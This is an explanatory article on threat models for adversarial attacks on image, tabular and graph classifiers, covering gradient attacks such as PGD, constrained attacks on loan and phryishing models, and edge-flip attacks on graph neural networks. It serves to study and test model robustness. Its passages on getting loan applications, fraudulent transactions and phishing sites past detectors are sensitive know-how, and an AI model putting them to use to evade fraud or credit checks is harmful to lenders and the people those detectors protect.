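# Threat models for adversarial changes to graphs, compared with images and tables

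## What is a threat model, and what does a classifier see in an image, a table and a graph?

A threat model in machine learning is a description of what an attacker wants, what the attacker may change and by how much, what the attacker knows, and when the attack happens. The idea belongs to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the statistical way models learn from data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates attacks on simple spam filters to 2004 and the gradient-guided attacks that are now standard to 2013. Attacks on graphs, which are sets of nodes with edges between some pairs, came later. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) presented *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* as the first study of such attacks on graphs whose nodes have features.

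In the best-known case, small changes to a stop sign, such as a few black and white stickers, can lead a neural network to classify a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign, although any driver would still recognize the stop sign.

In a loan application, an attacker can slightly misstate figures that applicants supply themselves, such as income. A borrower who is likely to default gains by doing so. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) uses records from Lending Club, a platform on which individuals lend to one another. Its models classify loans as "fully paid" or "charged off", meaning that the borrower defaulted.

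A model that detects fake accounts on a social network can use each account's profile and its connections. The operator of a fake account can therefore change either the profile or the network around it. *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025), a survey, describes both kinds of attack. In one, the attacker adds a single carefully built fake account and connects it to the account it is meant to hide, so that both escape detection.

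In each case, the attacker looks for an adversarial example, which is an input changed within the permitted limits so that the model misclassifies it even though the correct answer has not changed. The sign still means stop, the borrower is no more likely to repay, and the account is still fake. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, expresses the limits as a distance. A changed input x′ qualifies if it is no further than some small ε from the original x and the model misclassifies it. This definition assumes that such small changes do not alter the true class.

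### The five parts of a threat model

Carlini and colleagues describe an attacker by goals, capabilities and knowledge, and NIST's classification adds the stage of learning at which the attack happens. "Capabilities" covers both the kind of change and the amount. Separating these two is useful for graphs, and gives a threat model five parts: goal, permitted changes, budget, knowledge and timing.

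**Goal.** An attacker may want any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. The loan applicant benefits only from an error that turns "charged off" into "fully paid". On a graph, the attacker must also choose whether to change one node's prediction (a single-node attack) or many predictions with one shared set of changes (a whole-graph attack). The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) lists this choice as a basic dimension of the threat, along with timing and knowledge. In work on images, "targeted" usually means that the attacker has picked the wrong class that the model should output, but in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) it means that the attacker has picked the nodes.

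A threat model defines which parts of the input an attacker can change. These could be pixels in an image, columns in a table, or edges and node features in a graph, where the attacker may also be able to add new nodes.

The **budget** is the limit on the total size, number or cost of the changes, written ε for images and Δ for graphs. Cost doesn't have to be a distance. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (2023) limits how much money an attacker can spend on changing a table. *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (2019) includes a scenario where changing an edge costs 1, 10 or 100, depending on who controls the nodes at its ends. The permitted changes and the budget together define the perturbation set, which is the set of all changed inputs that the threat model allows.

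**Knowledge.** A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge, and can often do no more than submit inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker falls between the two. Papers define these terms differently. The black-box attacker of Jin and colleagues lacks the model's parameters and the training labels but can see every edge and every node's features, which is much more than NIST's black-box attacker can see. Such access is sometimes realistic. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026), which calls its own setting grey-box, points out that anyone can look up citation links and the contents and topics of papers on services such as Google Scholar, but cannot access the model that classifies the papers.

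**Timing.** An evasion attack changes the data after training, when the model is fixed, while a poisoning attack changes the data the model will train on.

The table lists the five parts for each of the three cases. The photograph column describes the usual laboratory version, in which the attacker edits the image file but not the sign itself. The loan column follows Niewzwaag and colleagues. The last column is one plausible choice among many.

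| | Photograph of a stop sign | Loan application | Account in a social network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The classifier outputs "speed limit" | The model outputs "fully paid" for a loan that will default | The detector outputs "genuine" for a fake account |
| Permitted changes | Any pixel value | Income, debt-to-income ratio, balance and utilisation of revolving credit; in one attack also loan purpose and postcode | Friendships that involve at least one account under the attacker's control |
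| Budget | No pixel moves by more than ε | For the attacks with a fixed ε, no column moves by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 | At most Δ friendships added or removed |
| Knowledge | Architecture and weights | Full access for three attacks; no access to gradients for the fourth | The network and some labels, without the model |
| Timing | After training | After training | Before or after training |

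Carlini and colleagues recommend stating all this explicitly, even when nobody is worried about an actual attacker. A claim of robustness without a threat model is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. It is trivially false if the attacker may replace the photograph with a different one, because that would defeat any classifier.

### Pixels, columns and edges as numbers

A classifier receives a greyscale photograph as a rectangular grid of numbers, one for each pixel, commonly from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour photograph has three such grids. All the numbers are of the same kind, and each can change slightly without anyone noticing. NIST notes that images form a continuous domain, and an attacker can apply gradient methods directly. The gradient gives the direction to change every pixel so that the model's error grows fastest.

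The loan application is a single row of a table with several kinds of columns. The Lending Club extract has 396,030 rows and 28 features. Niewzwaag and colleagues rescaled the continuous columns to run from 0 to 1. Loans in the extract range from 500 to 40,000 dollars, so a loan of 12,000 becomes (12,000 − 500) / (40,000 − 500), or about 0.29. The term of the loan, 36 or 60 months, becomes 0 or 1. The credit grade, from A1 to G5, becomes a whole number from 1 to 35. Home ownership has no natural order, so it becomes a "one-hot" block of columns, one for each option, with a 1 under the option that applies and 0 under the others. A shift of 0.05 makes sense in the income column but not in the home-ownership block, where every entry must be 0 or 1.

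For a graph, the classifier needs two tables, a feature matrix X and an adjacency matrix A. X has one row for each node, much like the rows of the loan table. A is a square table of zeros and ones that records which pairs of nodes share an edge. Zügner and colleagues wrote a graph as G = (A, X), and *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) still uses this pair.

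Suppose a network has five accounts. Accounts 1, 2 and 3 are all friends with one another. Account 3 is also a friend of account 4, and account 4 of account 5, which has no other friends. The adjacency matrix is then:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

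The two halves mirror each other because friendship is mutual. Each row sums to its node's degree, which is the number of edges at that node. The five accounts have degrees 2, 2, 3, 2 and 1. Adding or removing an edge is called an edge flip because it changes a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0.

If accounts 1, 2 and 3 are genuine and 4 and 5 are fake, four of the five edges connect accounts of the same class, and only the friendship between 3 and 4 links a genuine account to a fake one. The tendency of linked nodes to share a class is called homophily, and much of the benefit of using a graph for classification depends on it.

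Real graphs are far larger, and most pairs of nodes have no edge between them. Cora, a citation network used for tests in many attack papers, has 2,708 scientific papers as nodes, 5,429 citation links as edges, 1,433 features that record words, and seven topics as classes (Kipf and Welling, 2016, *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*). About 0.15 per cent of its roughly 3.7 million possible pairs of nodes have an edge.

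### How a graph neural network uses the edges

A graph neural network (GNN) computes each node's prediction from the features of that node and nearby nodes. It does this by message passing, in which every layer combines each node's current values with those of its neighbours.

The simplest way to combine values is to average them. Suppose each account in the example has one feature, the share of its posts that link to an outside site. This is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for the genuine accounts, and 0.8 and 0.9 for the fake ones. After one step of averaging, account 4 has the mean of its own value and those of its friends, accounts 3 and 5, which is (0.3 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 3, or 0.67. Account 3 has (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.8) / 4, or 0.35. Account 5 has 0.85, and accounts 1 and 2 each have 0.2. A second step averages these new values. Account 5 moves to 0.76, which depends partly on account 3's original value,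 through account 4, although 3 and 5 are not friends.

Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN), the model that graph attacks most often take as their example, puts trainable weights around two such steps:

Z = softmax( Â ReLU( Â X W⁽⁰⁾ ) W⁽¹⁾ )

The formula is easiest to read from the inside outwards.

- X is the feature matrix.
- Â is a rescaled adjacency matrix, Â = D̃^(−1/2) Ã D̃^(−1/2). In it Ã = A + I is the adjacency matrix with ones along the diagonal (I is the identity matrix), so that every node also counts as its own neighbour. D̃ has the row sums of Ã on its diagonal, in other words each node's degree plus one, and zeros elsewhere.
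- W⁽⁰⁾ and W⁽¹⁾ are tables of weights, which training sets. They turn the mixed features first into intermediate values and then into one score for each class.
- ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero.
- softmax turns each node's scores into probabilities that add up to one.
- Z holds the result, with a row for each node and a column for each class.

Multiplying by Â is the message-passing step. For two linked nodes i and j with degrees dᵢ and dⱼ, the entry of Â is 1/√((dᵢ + 1)(dⱼ + 1)), so a neighbour with many edges gets less weight than one with few. For account 4, the weights are 0.29 for account 3, 0.33 for account 4 itself and 0.41 for account 5. The weighted sum of their values is 0.72, compared with 0.67 from plain averaging.

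Because Â appears twice, a node's prediction depends on everything up to two edges away. To train the weights, Kipf and Welling compared Z with the known classes of only 20 nodes per class, but the computation also used the features and edges of all the other nodes. A trained loan model, by contrast, scores each row by itself.

### Measuring a change

Three distances are common in threat models. The L0 distance is the number of entries that differ, the L2 distance is the straight-line distance, and the L∞ distance is the largest change to any one entry. If (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) becomes (0.2, 0.8, 0.5), two entries differ, by 0.3 and 0.4. The L0 distance is 2, the L2 distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and the L∞ distance is 0.4.

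The choice of distance measure is part of the threat model, and results under one measure do not carry over to another. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence that is claimed to withstand changes up to an L2 distance of 1.5. Defeating it with changes below 0.1 in L∞ distance reveals something useful about the system, but refutes the claim only if those changes also stay within 1.5 in L2. For images, the limit is usually on L∞ distance. For data made of zeros and ones, Carlini and colleagues suggest L0 as the more natural choice. L0 suits an adjacency matrix better because flipping an entry changes it by exactly 1, so the L∞ distance between two different graphs is 1 whether they differ in one edge or in a thousand.

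### The attack as an optimisation problem

With these pieces the attacker's task fits on one line. Günnemann, in *Graph Neural Networks*, a chapter on robustness by one of the authors of the 2018 study, states it in a form that amounts to this:

maximise O( f(G′) ) over all G′ in Φ(G)

Here G is the original graph, Φ(G) is the perturbation set, G′ is a changed graph from that set, f is the model, and O is the attacker's objective, a number that grows as the attacker gets closer to the goal. The same line describes the other two cases if G is an image or a row of a table. O encodes the attacker's goal, and Φ(G) encodes the permitted changes and the budget. The timing of the attack determines whether f stays fixed or is trained on G′. The attacker's knowledge has no symbol, but it determines whether the attacker can evaluate f or has to work with a substitute.

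Zügner and colleagues chose as their objective the log-probability of the most likely other class minus the log-probability of the node's original class. Suppose the detector gives account 4 a probability of 0.7 of being fake and 0.3 of being genuine. The objective is then ln 0.3 − ln 0.7, or about −0.85. It is positive when "genuine" is the more likely class, so any G′ in the perturbation set that raises it above zero is a successful attack.

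With five accounts, one could test every possible graph. There are ten pairs of accounts, so 10 graphs differ from the original in one edge and 45 differ in two. On Cora, about 6.7 trillion graphs differ from the original in exactly two edges. Carlini and colleagues note more generally that the worst case is often computable in theory but usually intractable in practice, so published attacks approximate it. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that no successful one exists.

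The formula does not require a human opponent. Günnemann gives the example of gene interaction networks, whose construction often leaves spurious edges in the data. A biologist who wants to know how badly ten wrong edges could affect a prediction faces the same maximisation as a fraudster who can flip ten edges. The biologist does not need the assumptions about an attacker's knowledge, however, and may care about a different perturbation set. Random testing is a poor substitute for this maximisation when failures are rare. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion times, whereas a search for the worst case may find the failure directly.

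According to Günnemann, the problem is especially hard on graphs because the changes are discrete, the instances depend on one another, and there is no obvious measure of how similar two graphs are. Jin and colleagues give the same three reasons.

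## What counts as a small change to an image or a table?

A change to an image usually counts as small if no single number in the image changes by much. Researchers often test this rule on CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes such as ships, dogs and trucks. Each photograph is 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Dividing them by 255 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard budget is ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, in L∞ distance, so a value of 120 on the original scale can become anything from 112 to 128.

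The set of images within this distance is called an "L∞ ball", although its shape is a box with 3,072 dimensions. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any one value, so the limit applies to each value separately, and an attacker can change all 3,072 by the full 8 steps at once. The L2 distance from the original can then reach 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74.

A second common threat model for CIFAR-10 limits the L2 distance to 0.5. The limit applies to all the values together, so an attacker can change every value by 0.009, which is about 2 steps out of 255, or change a single value by 0.5, which is about 127 steps. Neither of the two threat models' perturbation sets contains the other.

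### How tiny changes add up

It may seem strange that a change of 8 steps out of 255 could turn a dog into a truck. A model with a linear score shows how this can happen. Suppose the model computes

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and answers "dog" if s(x) is positive. An attacker who adds δᵢ to each value xᵢ shifts the score by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. Each δᵢ must lie between −ε and ε, so no term can be larger than ε|wᵢ|. A term reaches this maximum when the attacker moves the value by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. The largest possible shift is therefore

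ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Suppose each of the 3,072 weights is either 0.05 or −0.05. Moving one value by 8/255 shifts the score by 0.0016. Moving every value by that amount, each in the direction that helps the attacker, shifts it by 4.8. Random noise of the same size would barely affect this model. If each direction were chosen at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.09.

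With an L2 budget, the largest shift is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For the same model and a budget of 0.5, this is about 1.4. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary image classifiers, describes an L2 budget of 0.5 as a weaker threat than an L∞ budget of 8/255. This is also true for the linear model as long as many values affect the score. If the score depended on only one value, the L2 attacker could shift it 16 times as far as the L∞ attacker.

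### Gradient steps

A neural network's score is not linear, but over a short distance a linear score approximates it well. The gradient then takes the place of the weights. If L is the model's loss, a number that measures its error on the correct class y, the attacker can compute

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The fast gradient sign method needs one gradient calculation and moves every value by the full ε, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient entry. If the gradient for three values is 0.9, −0.02 and 0.3, the method moves them by +ε, −ε and +ε. The size of each entry makes no difference because the limit applies to each value separately. An L2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes, so the best step for a linear score is proportional to the gradient, and values with larger entries move further.

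A single long step can miss, because the gradient at the end of the step may differ from the gradient at the start. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ).

The step size is α, and the projection Π moves any value outside its permitted range to the nearest permitted value. In the earlier example, the pixel value starts at 120. With steps of 0.8, it reaches 128 after ten steps if the gradient stays positive, and the projection then holds it there. If the gradient changes sign before that, the value starts to fall. Many attacks start from a random point in the ball instead of the original image, which makes them less likely to get stuck in the same place each time.

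*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) describes PGD as the foundation of state-of-the-art attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses settings typical of current tests, with ε = 8/255, steps of ε/10, and runs of 20 and 100 steps. Twenty such steps are just enough to move a value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Attacks on graphs also use gradients, but they cannot change an edge in steps of ε/10.

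### When a small ball preserves the label

The L∞ ball does not directly constrain what a picture shows. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) explain that researchers still assume the true class stays the same because people perceive a slightly changed image as the original. The limit also keeps the image meaningful, because an attacker cannot replace it with noise.

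The assumption clearly fails if ε is too large. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, because every value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the middle, and no classifier could then do better than guessing. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack, falls well before that point. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, with one of the training methods it compares, a small network on CIFAR-10 has a robust accuracy of 46.95 per cent at ε = 8/255, 22.29 per cent at 16/255 and 11.48 per cent at 32/255. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10 per cent.

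A limit on distance also excludes changes that don't affect the label. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) cites 2018 work by Sharif and colleagues, who found that a rotated copy of a picture can look almost the same to a person and yet be far from the original in any of the usual distances. This happens because these distances compare each value only with the value at the same position. In an extreme case, shifting a pattern of alternating black and white pixels sideways by one pixel keeps the pattern the same but changes every value by 1, which gives an L∞ distance of 1 and an L2 distance of about 55.

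The opposite error also occurs when two images are close in distance but show different things. A change within the budget can therefore alter the true class. A model that changes its answer on such an image is correct, but a test that assumes a fixed label counts the new answer as an error.

Ballet and colleagues point to attacks that make a visible change to a small area, including a patch that makes a classifier give the same answer for any picture. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels covers 75 of the 3,072 values, about 2.4 per cent. Those values may change completely, so the patched image lies far outside the L∞ ball, but the main object usually remains recognisable. The stickers on the stop sign are closer to this threat model than to the L∞ ball.

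### How well image classifiers do

A simple perturbation set lets many groups test against exactly the same one. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models this way with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks that need no tuning for each model. A model succeeds on an image only if none of the four attacks causes an error.

In April 2026 the best entry for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where an attacker can move each value by up to 8 steps, had a robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent, so it failed on more than a quarter of test images under attack. It classified 93.68 per cent of unchanged images correctly. Its training data included 300 million synthetic images. The model was published in 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first.

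An entry called MeanSparse scores higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28 per cent, and Bunzel names it as the most robust model. RobustBench also records the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved, which for MeanSparse is 73.10 per cent, under a version of PGD that accounts for the model's added component. Both tests used the same perturbation set. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a better attack can lower it without any change in the threat model.

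The leading models are far from typical. Bunzel's averages for 98 robust CIFAR-10 models under the L∞ limit are 87.49 per cent on unchanged images and 53.44 per cent under attack. For 20 models under the L2 limit of 0.5, the averages are 91.79 per cent on unchanged images and 76.36 per cent under attack. The two groups contain different models, so the gap between their averages under attack doesn't measure the effect of the limit alone.

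Robust models are also less accurate on unchanged images. The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.50 per cent on CIFAR-10, and the 98 robust models average about 12 points less. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, the loss is 7.6 points. The second comparison gives a better estimate of how much robust training reduces accuracy, since many of the robust models use older designs.

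A budget does not transfer directly even between collections of images. The usual L∞ budget for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, is 4/255, half the budget for CIFAR-10. But an ImageNet image at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, so the L2 distance can reach about 6.1, compared with 1.74 on CIFAR-10.

### Why the same rule does not work for a table

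An L∞ ball treats all the numbers in the input alike. This makes sense for pixels, but not for the columns of a loan table. If the columns keep their original units, a limit of 1 lets an attacker change an income by one dollar or a yes-or-no answer from 0 to 1. Rescaling every column to run from 0 to 1 removes the units, but changes in different columns are still hard to compare. On the Lending Club data, a limit of 0.1 then allows a change of 3,950 dollars in the loan amount. The distance doesn't account for how suspicious a loan officer would find that change compared with a change of a tenth of the range in another column.

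Categorical features are also a problem. If housing status is encoded as (rents, owns), a change from renting to owning turns (1, 0) into (0, 1). An L∞ limit of at least 0.1 but below 1 forbids this change, yet allows a change to (0.9, 0.1), which doesn't describe any real applicant.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, question whether "imperceptible" has a meaning for tabular data. Their example is a fraud detector that takes as input the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. They ask whether changing $200 to $201, or an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible. Ballet and colleagues note that most people can check the class of a photograph by looking at it, whereas judging a row of financial data takes an expert.

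The attacker also cannot change some columns. For example, an applicant cannot edit the credit grade that the lender assigns. Other columns are determined by the rest of the row, so a change to one column can force a change in another.

Suppose an applicant earns $60,000 a year, or $5,000 a month, and pays $1,250 a month toward debt. The debt-to-income ratio is 1,250 / 5,000, or 25 per cent. If the applicant instead claims an income of $66,000, or $5,500 a month, the ratio must fall to 1,250 / 5,500, or 22.7 per cent. If an attack changes the income but leaves the ratio at 25 per cent, the row implies debt payments of $1,375, which contradicts the $1,250 on the form. A lender that calculates the ratio itself would never give the model such a row.

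The link also affects the budget. Suppose that income runs from 0 to $200,000 and the ratio from 0 to 50 per cent, and that no column may change by more than 0.1 of its range, the limit that Niewzwaag and colleagues used in their credit study. The limit on income alone would let the applicant claim up to $80,000. But the ratio, which is computed from income, may fall only from 25 to 20 per cent, and this caps the claimed income at $75,000.

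### Weighting the distance by importance

Ballet and colleagues keep the idea of an imperceptible change but replace the eye with an expert's attention. They assume that someone who checks a loan application looks hardest at the columns that matter most for the decision, such as income. The attacker should leave those alone and use columns that the expert is likely to ignore. Their measure of perceptibility multiplies the change in each column by an importance weight before computing a distance:

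d(r) = ‖r ⊙ v‖ₚ²

Here r lists the changes, v lists the weights, and ⊙ multiplies them column by column. If income has a weight of 0.9 and the number of pets a weight of 0.1, a change of 0.2 in income has a weighted size of 0.18, while a change of 0.5 in the number of pets has a weighted size of only 0.05. The second change is larger but, on this measure, harder to notice. The attack can work only if the model relies on columns that the expert considers unimportant.

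LowProFool, the method of Ballet and colleagues, uses gradient steps to push a row towards the desired class, with a penalty for weighted distance. It then keeps the row that fooled the model with the least perceptible change. They tested it on four sets of financial data, including Lending Club loans, with 250 test rows in each. It fooled the classifier almost 95 per cent of the time on three of the sets and 86 per cent on the fourth. DeepFool, a method from work on images, succeeded about 100 per cent of the time. LowProFool's changes were on average 1.7 times as large as DeepFool's in plain L2 distance but smaller in weighted distance, as intended. The fast gradient sign method succeeded between 0 and 59 per cent of the time.

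Ballet and colleagues judged whether these changes were small by comparing them with the distance from each row to its nearest neighbour. On three datasets, the average change was about 60 per cent smaller than that distance. On the Australian Credit data, the weighted change was four times that distance, so an altered row that fooled the model differed from the original more than two real applicants might differ from each other.

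The weakest part of this approach is the weights, which Ballet and colleagues took from the correlation between each column and the outcome, as a stand-in for an expert's judgement. Simonetto and colleagues note that nobody had compared such measures with human assessments. Ballet and colleagues' experiment also left out unordered categories and treated whole numbers as continuous, which avoided two of the main difficulties with tables.

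### Counting cost and profit

Kireev and colleagues replace the distance with a cost c(x, x′), the amount an attacker must spend to turn x into x′. They use this cost, rather than imperceptibility, as the main limit because a fraudster doesn't care whether a change looks small, as long as it works and is affordable. The cost can cover any kind of column and add up over several columns. It doesn't have to be the same in both directions, so raising a value may cost more than lowering it.

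They also consider what the attacker gains. The utility of a successful attack is

u(x′) = g(x′) − c(x, x′),

where g is the gain. Suppose a different phone costs the fraudster $300. Using it to get a $200 transaction past the detector loses $100, but using it for a $2,000 transaction earns $1,700. A limit on distance or cost alone treats these two attacks the same. Under the utility rule, the attacker goes ahead only if the profit exceeds some margin τ. If the gain is fixed for a given starting row, this amounts to a separate budget for each row, g(x) − τ.

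In experiments on three datasets, Kireev and colleagues found that protecting every row equally can reduce robustness against an attacker who goes after the valuable rows. A defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a system that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. Ben-Tov and colleagues object that someone must still set the cost of changing each column by hand, and that the costs set for one application are of no use in another.

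Kireev and colleagues also drop the requirement that the correct class stays the same. This is reasonable for their example, because a fraudulent transaction is fraudulent whatever phone the fraudster uses. It is less reasonable for credit, where an applicant who asks for a smaller loan may really become more likely to repay. The model's new answer may then be right, so a change can be affordable and profitable without being an adversarial example in the sense used so far.

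### Keeping the changed row possible

Simonetto and colleagues keep a distance limit but add a requirement that the changed row could exist. Their perturbation set is

{ δ : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ satisfies Ω },

where Ω is a list of constraints. The constraints are of four types. They fix the columns that an attacker cannot change, set upper and lower bounds, state whether a column is continuous, discrete or categorical, and describe relations between columns. For a set of 1.2 million Lending Club loans, Simonetto and colleagues fixed the 19 features that the company controls and wrote down 10 relations, 7 of them non-linear.

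Their Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) has two stages. The first is a form of PGD that subtracts a penalty from the objective when a row violates a constraint. After each step, a repair operation recalculates any column that is calculated from others. For example, if the attack has raised the income, the repair updates the debt-to-income ratio. The step size starts at 2ε and halves when progress stalls. If this stage fails on a row, CAA runs a slower genetic search, which produces variations of the row and keeps the best in each of 100 rounds.

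Simonetto and colleagues tested CAA with an L2 budget of 0.5 on five neural network designs and four datasets, which cover loans, phishing addresses, network traffic and the survival of intensive-care patients. They attacked only the class an attacker would want to escape, such as loans that end in default, and counted an attack as failed if it produced an impossible row.

On the loan data, the five models identified between 66 and 70 per cent of defaults before the attack. CAA reduced this to between 0.0 and 7.9 per cent for four models. The fifth, STG, a network that learns which columns to ignore, fell only from 66.4 to 53.6 per cent. LowProFool lowered the accuracy of only one of the five models, from 69.5 to 69.2 per cent. LowProFool's high success rate in its original tests is therefore weak evidence of how well it works when attacks must satisfy all the constraints.

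On the loan data, the gradient stage left the accuracy of TabNet, one of the five networks, at 30.4 per cent without the repair step and 6.3 per cent with it. A gradient attack that ignores computed columns can thus make a credit model look much more robust than it is. The repair had almost no effect on the other three datasets.

The choice of search also mattered on the network-traffic data, which has 360 constraints. The gradient stage found no successful attack on any of the five models. The genetic search then reduced TabNet from 96.1 per cent to zero and VIME, another neural network, from 95.1 to 40.8 per cent, but found no successful attack on two others. With 1,000 rounds of search instead of 100, VIME fell to zero as well.

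Even CAA doesn't always find the worst case. On the loan data, STG's accuracy was 38.5 per cent at a budget of 1 and 48.9 per cent at a budget of 5. Every change allowed at the smaller budget is also allowed at the larger one, so the true worst-case accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. At a budget of 5, the attack must have missed examples that it had found at a budget of 1.

### Learning the constraints from data

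Writing constraints by hand takes knowledge of each field. CaFA, a system by Ben-Tov and colleagues, learns them from the table instead. It looks for combinations of facts that almost never occur and forbids them. It allows a few exceptions because real data contain errors and unusual cases.

CaFA next applies a version of PGD that scales the step to each column's range, rounds values in whole-number columns, and switches categories outright instead of mixing them. It limits the change in each ordered column to 1/30 of the column's range, which would be about $1,300 for the Lending Club loan amounts. An optional stage freezes the least useful columns one by one to reduce the number of changes. Finally, a logic solver searches for a nearby row that satisfies the learned constraints.

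Ben-Tov and colleagues tested their system, CAFA, on phishing detection, bank marketing and income prediction, using two kinds of neural network and datasets with 10 to 13 columns each. Successful attacks that satisfied the constraints changed 15 to 30 per cent of the columns on average. Earlier researchers had argued that constraints of this kind make models more robust, because their own attacks on phishing detection succeeded at most 60 per cent of the time under a different set of learned constraints. CAFA's attack succeeded 87.6 per cent of the time under those same constraints, so at least part of the apparent robustness came from weak attacks.

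Learned constraints add uncertainty, because nobody knows exactly which rows are possible. On the bank data, Ben-Tov and colleagues chose a set of 5,000 constraints, which accepted 88.3 per cent of genuine test rows and rejected 75.1 per cent of rows that they had made impossible. A set of 3.5 million rejected all the impossible rows but accepted only 14.4 per cent of the genuine ones. Some rules also hold for nearly everyone without being necessary. In the bank data, 99.8 per cent of rows satisfy the rule that a student is single and at most 35 years old, but an attacker could certainly find a married student.

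Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether the changes could be made to real phishing sites. They took 11 sites that their detector had caught, computed a changed row for each, and tried to edit the web address and the page to match it. They got up to about 55 per cent of the sites past the detector. The learned constraints did not help. Limiting the number of changed columns worked at least as well and reduced the work of editing the pages. Eleven sites are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that a plain count of changes can be a useful budget for a table.

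### Foundation models for tables

Most of these experiments trained a separate model for each table. Developers of a tabular foundation model instead train it once, on a large number of synthetic tables. A user then gives the model some labelled rows as context, along with a new row, and it predicts the new row's label without further training.

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, ran CAA against two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. The attacker knew the weights and the context but could change only the new row, again with a budget of 0.5. The table gives the percentage of loan defaults that each model still identified. The gradient stage does not apply to the random forest or XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees.

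| Model | No attack | Gradient stage alone | Full CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 66.0 | 56.1 | 52.6 |
| Random forest | 64.6 | – | 27.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 | – | 10.3 |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 | 22.4 | 9.0 |
| TabICL | 59.6 | 18.5 | 10.2 |

The foundation models did about as badly as XGBoost on loans. On phishing addresses, TabPFNv2 kept 25.2 per cent and XGBoost 16.3, but on intensive-care records XGBoost did better, with 35.7 per cent against 30.8.

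The attacker may not even need access to the foundation model. Djilani and colleagues also tested TabPFNv2 on rows they had built to fool VIME. TabPFNv2's accuracy on the loans fell to 9.9 per cent, nearly as low as under a direct attack.

As a defence, Djilani and colleagues replaced some of the context rows with attacked versions that kept their correct labels. This raised robust accuracy on the loans from 9.9 to as much as 41.2 per cent without changing the model's weights. These figures cover only loans that end in default, so a model that predicted default for every applicant would score 100 per cent however the attacker changed the rows. A version of STG trained on attacked examples scored 81.5 per cent under attack, more than the ordinary version scores with no attack. Part of that gain may come from predicting default more often.

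*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports results more favourable to TabPFN, which had a higher average score than XGBoost across 49 classification datasets under each of eight kinds of manipulation. TabPFN's lowest average was 0.756, compared with 0.854 on clean data. XGBoost averaged 0.737 under the same manipulation, and the difference between the two models could be due to chance. The study doesn't contradict the collapse on the loan data, because its manipulations are not CAA and its scores are not accuracies on defaults. But it does show that models may rank differently under different sets of attacks.

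### One changed example, one changed prediction

After training, a model for images or ordinary tables computes each prediction from a single image or row. An attacker who changes one photograph in a test set of 10,000 cannot affect the predictions for the other 9,999. Similarly, an applicant who lies about income changes only the decision on that application.

Each example can therefore have its own budget, and a tester can attack the examples one at a time. CAA uses this to run its slower search only on the rows where its gradient stage did not fool the model. The model's robust accuracy is then the share of rows on which no attack succeeded.

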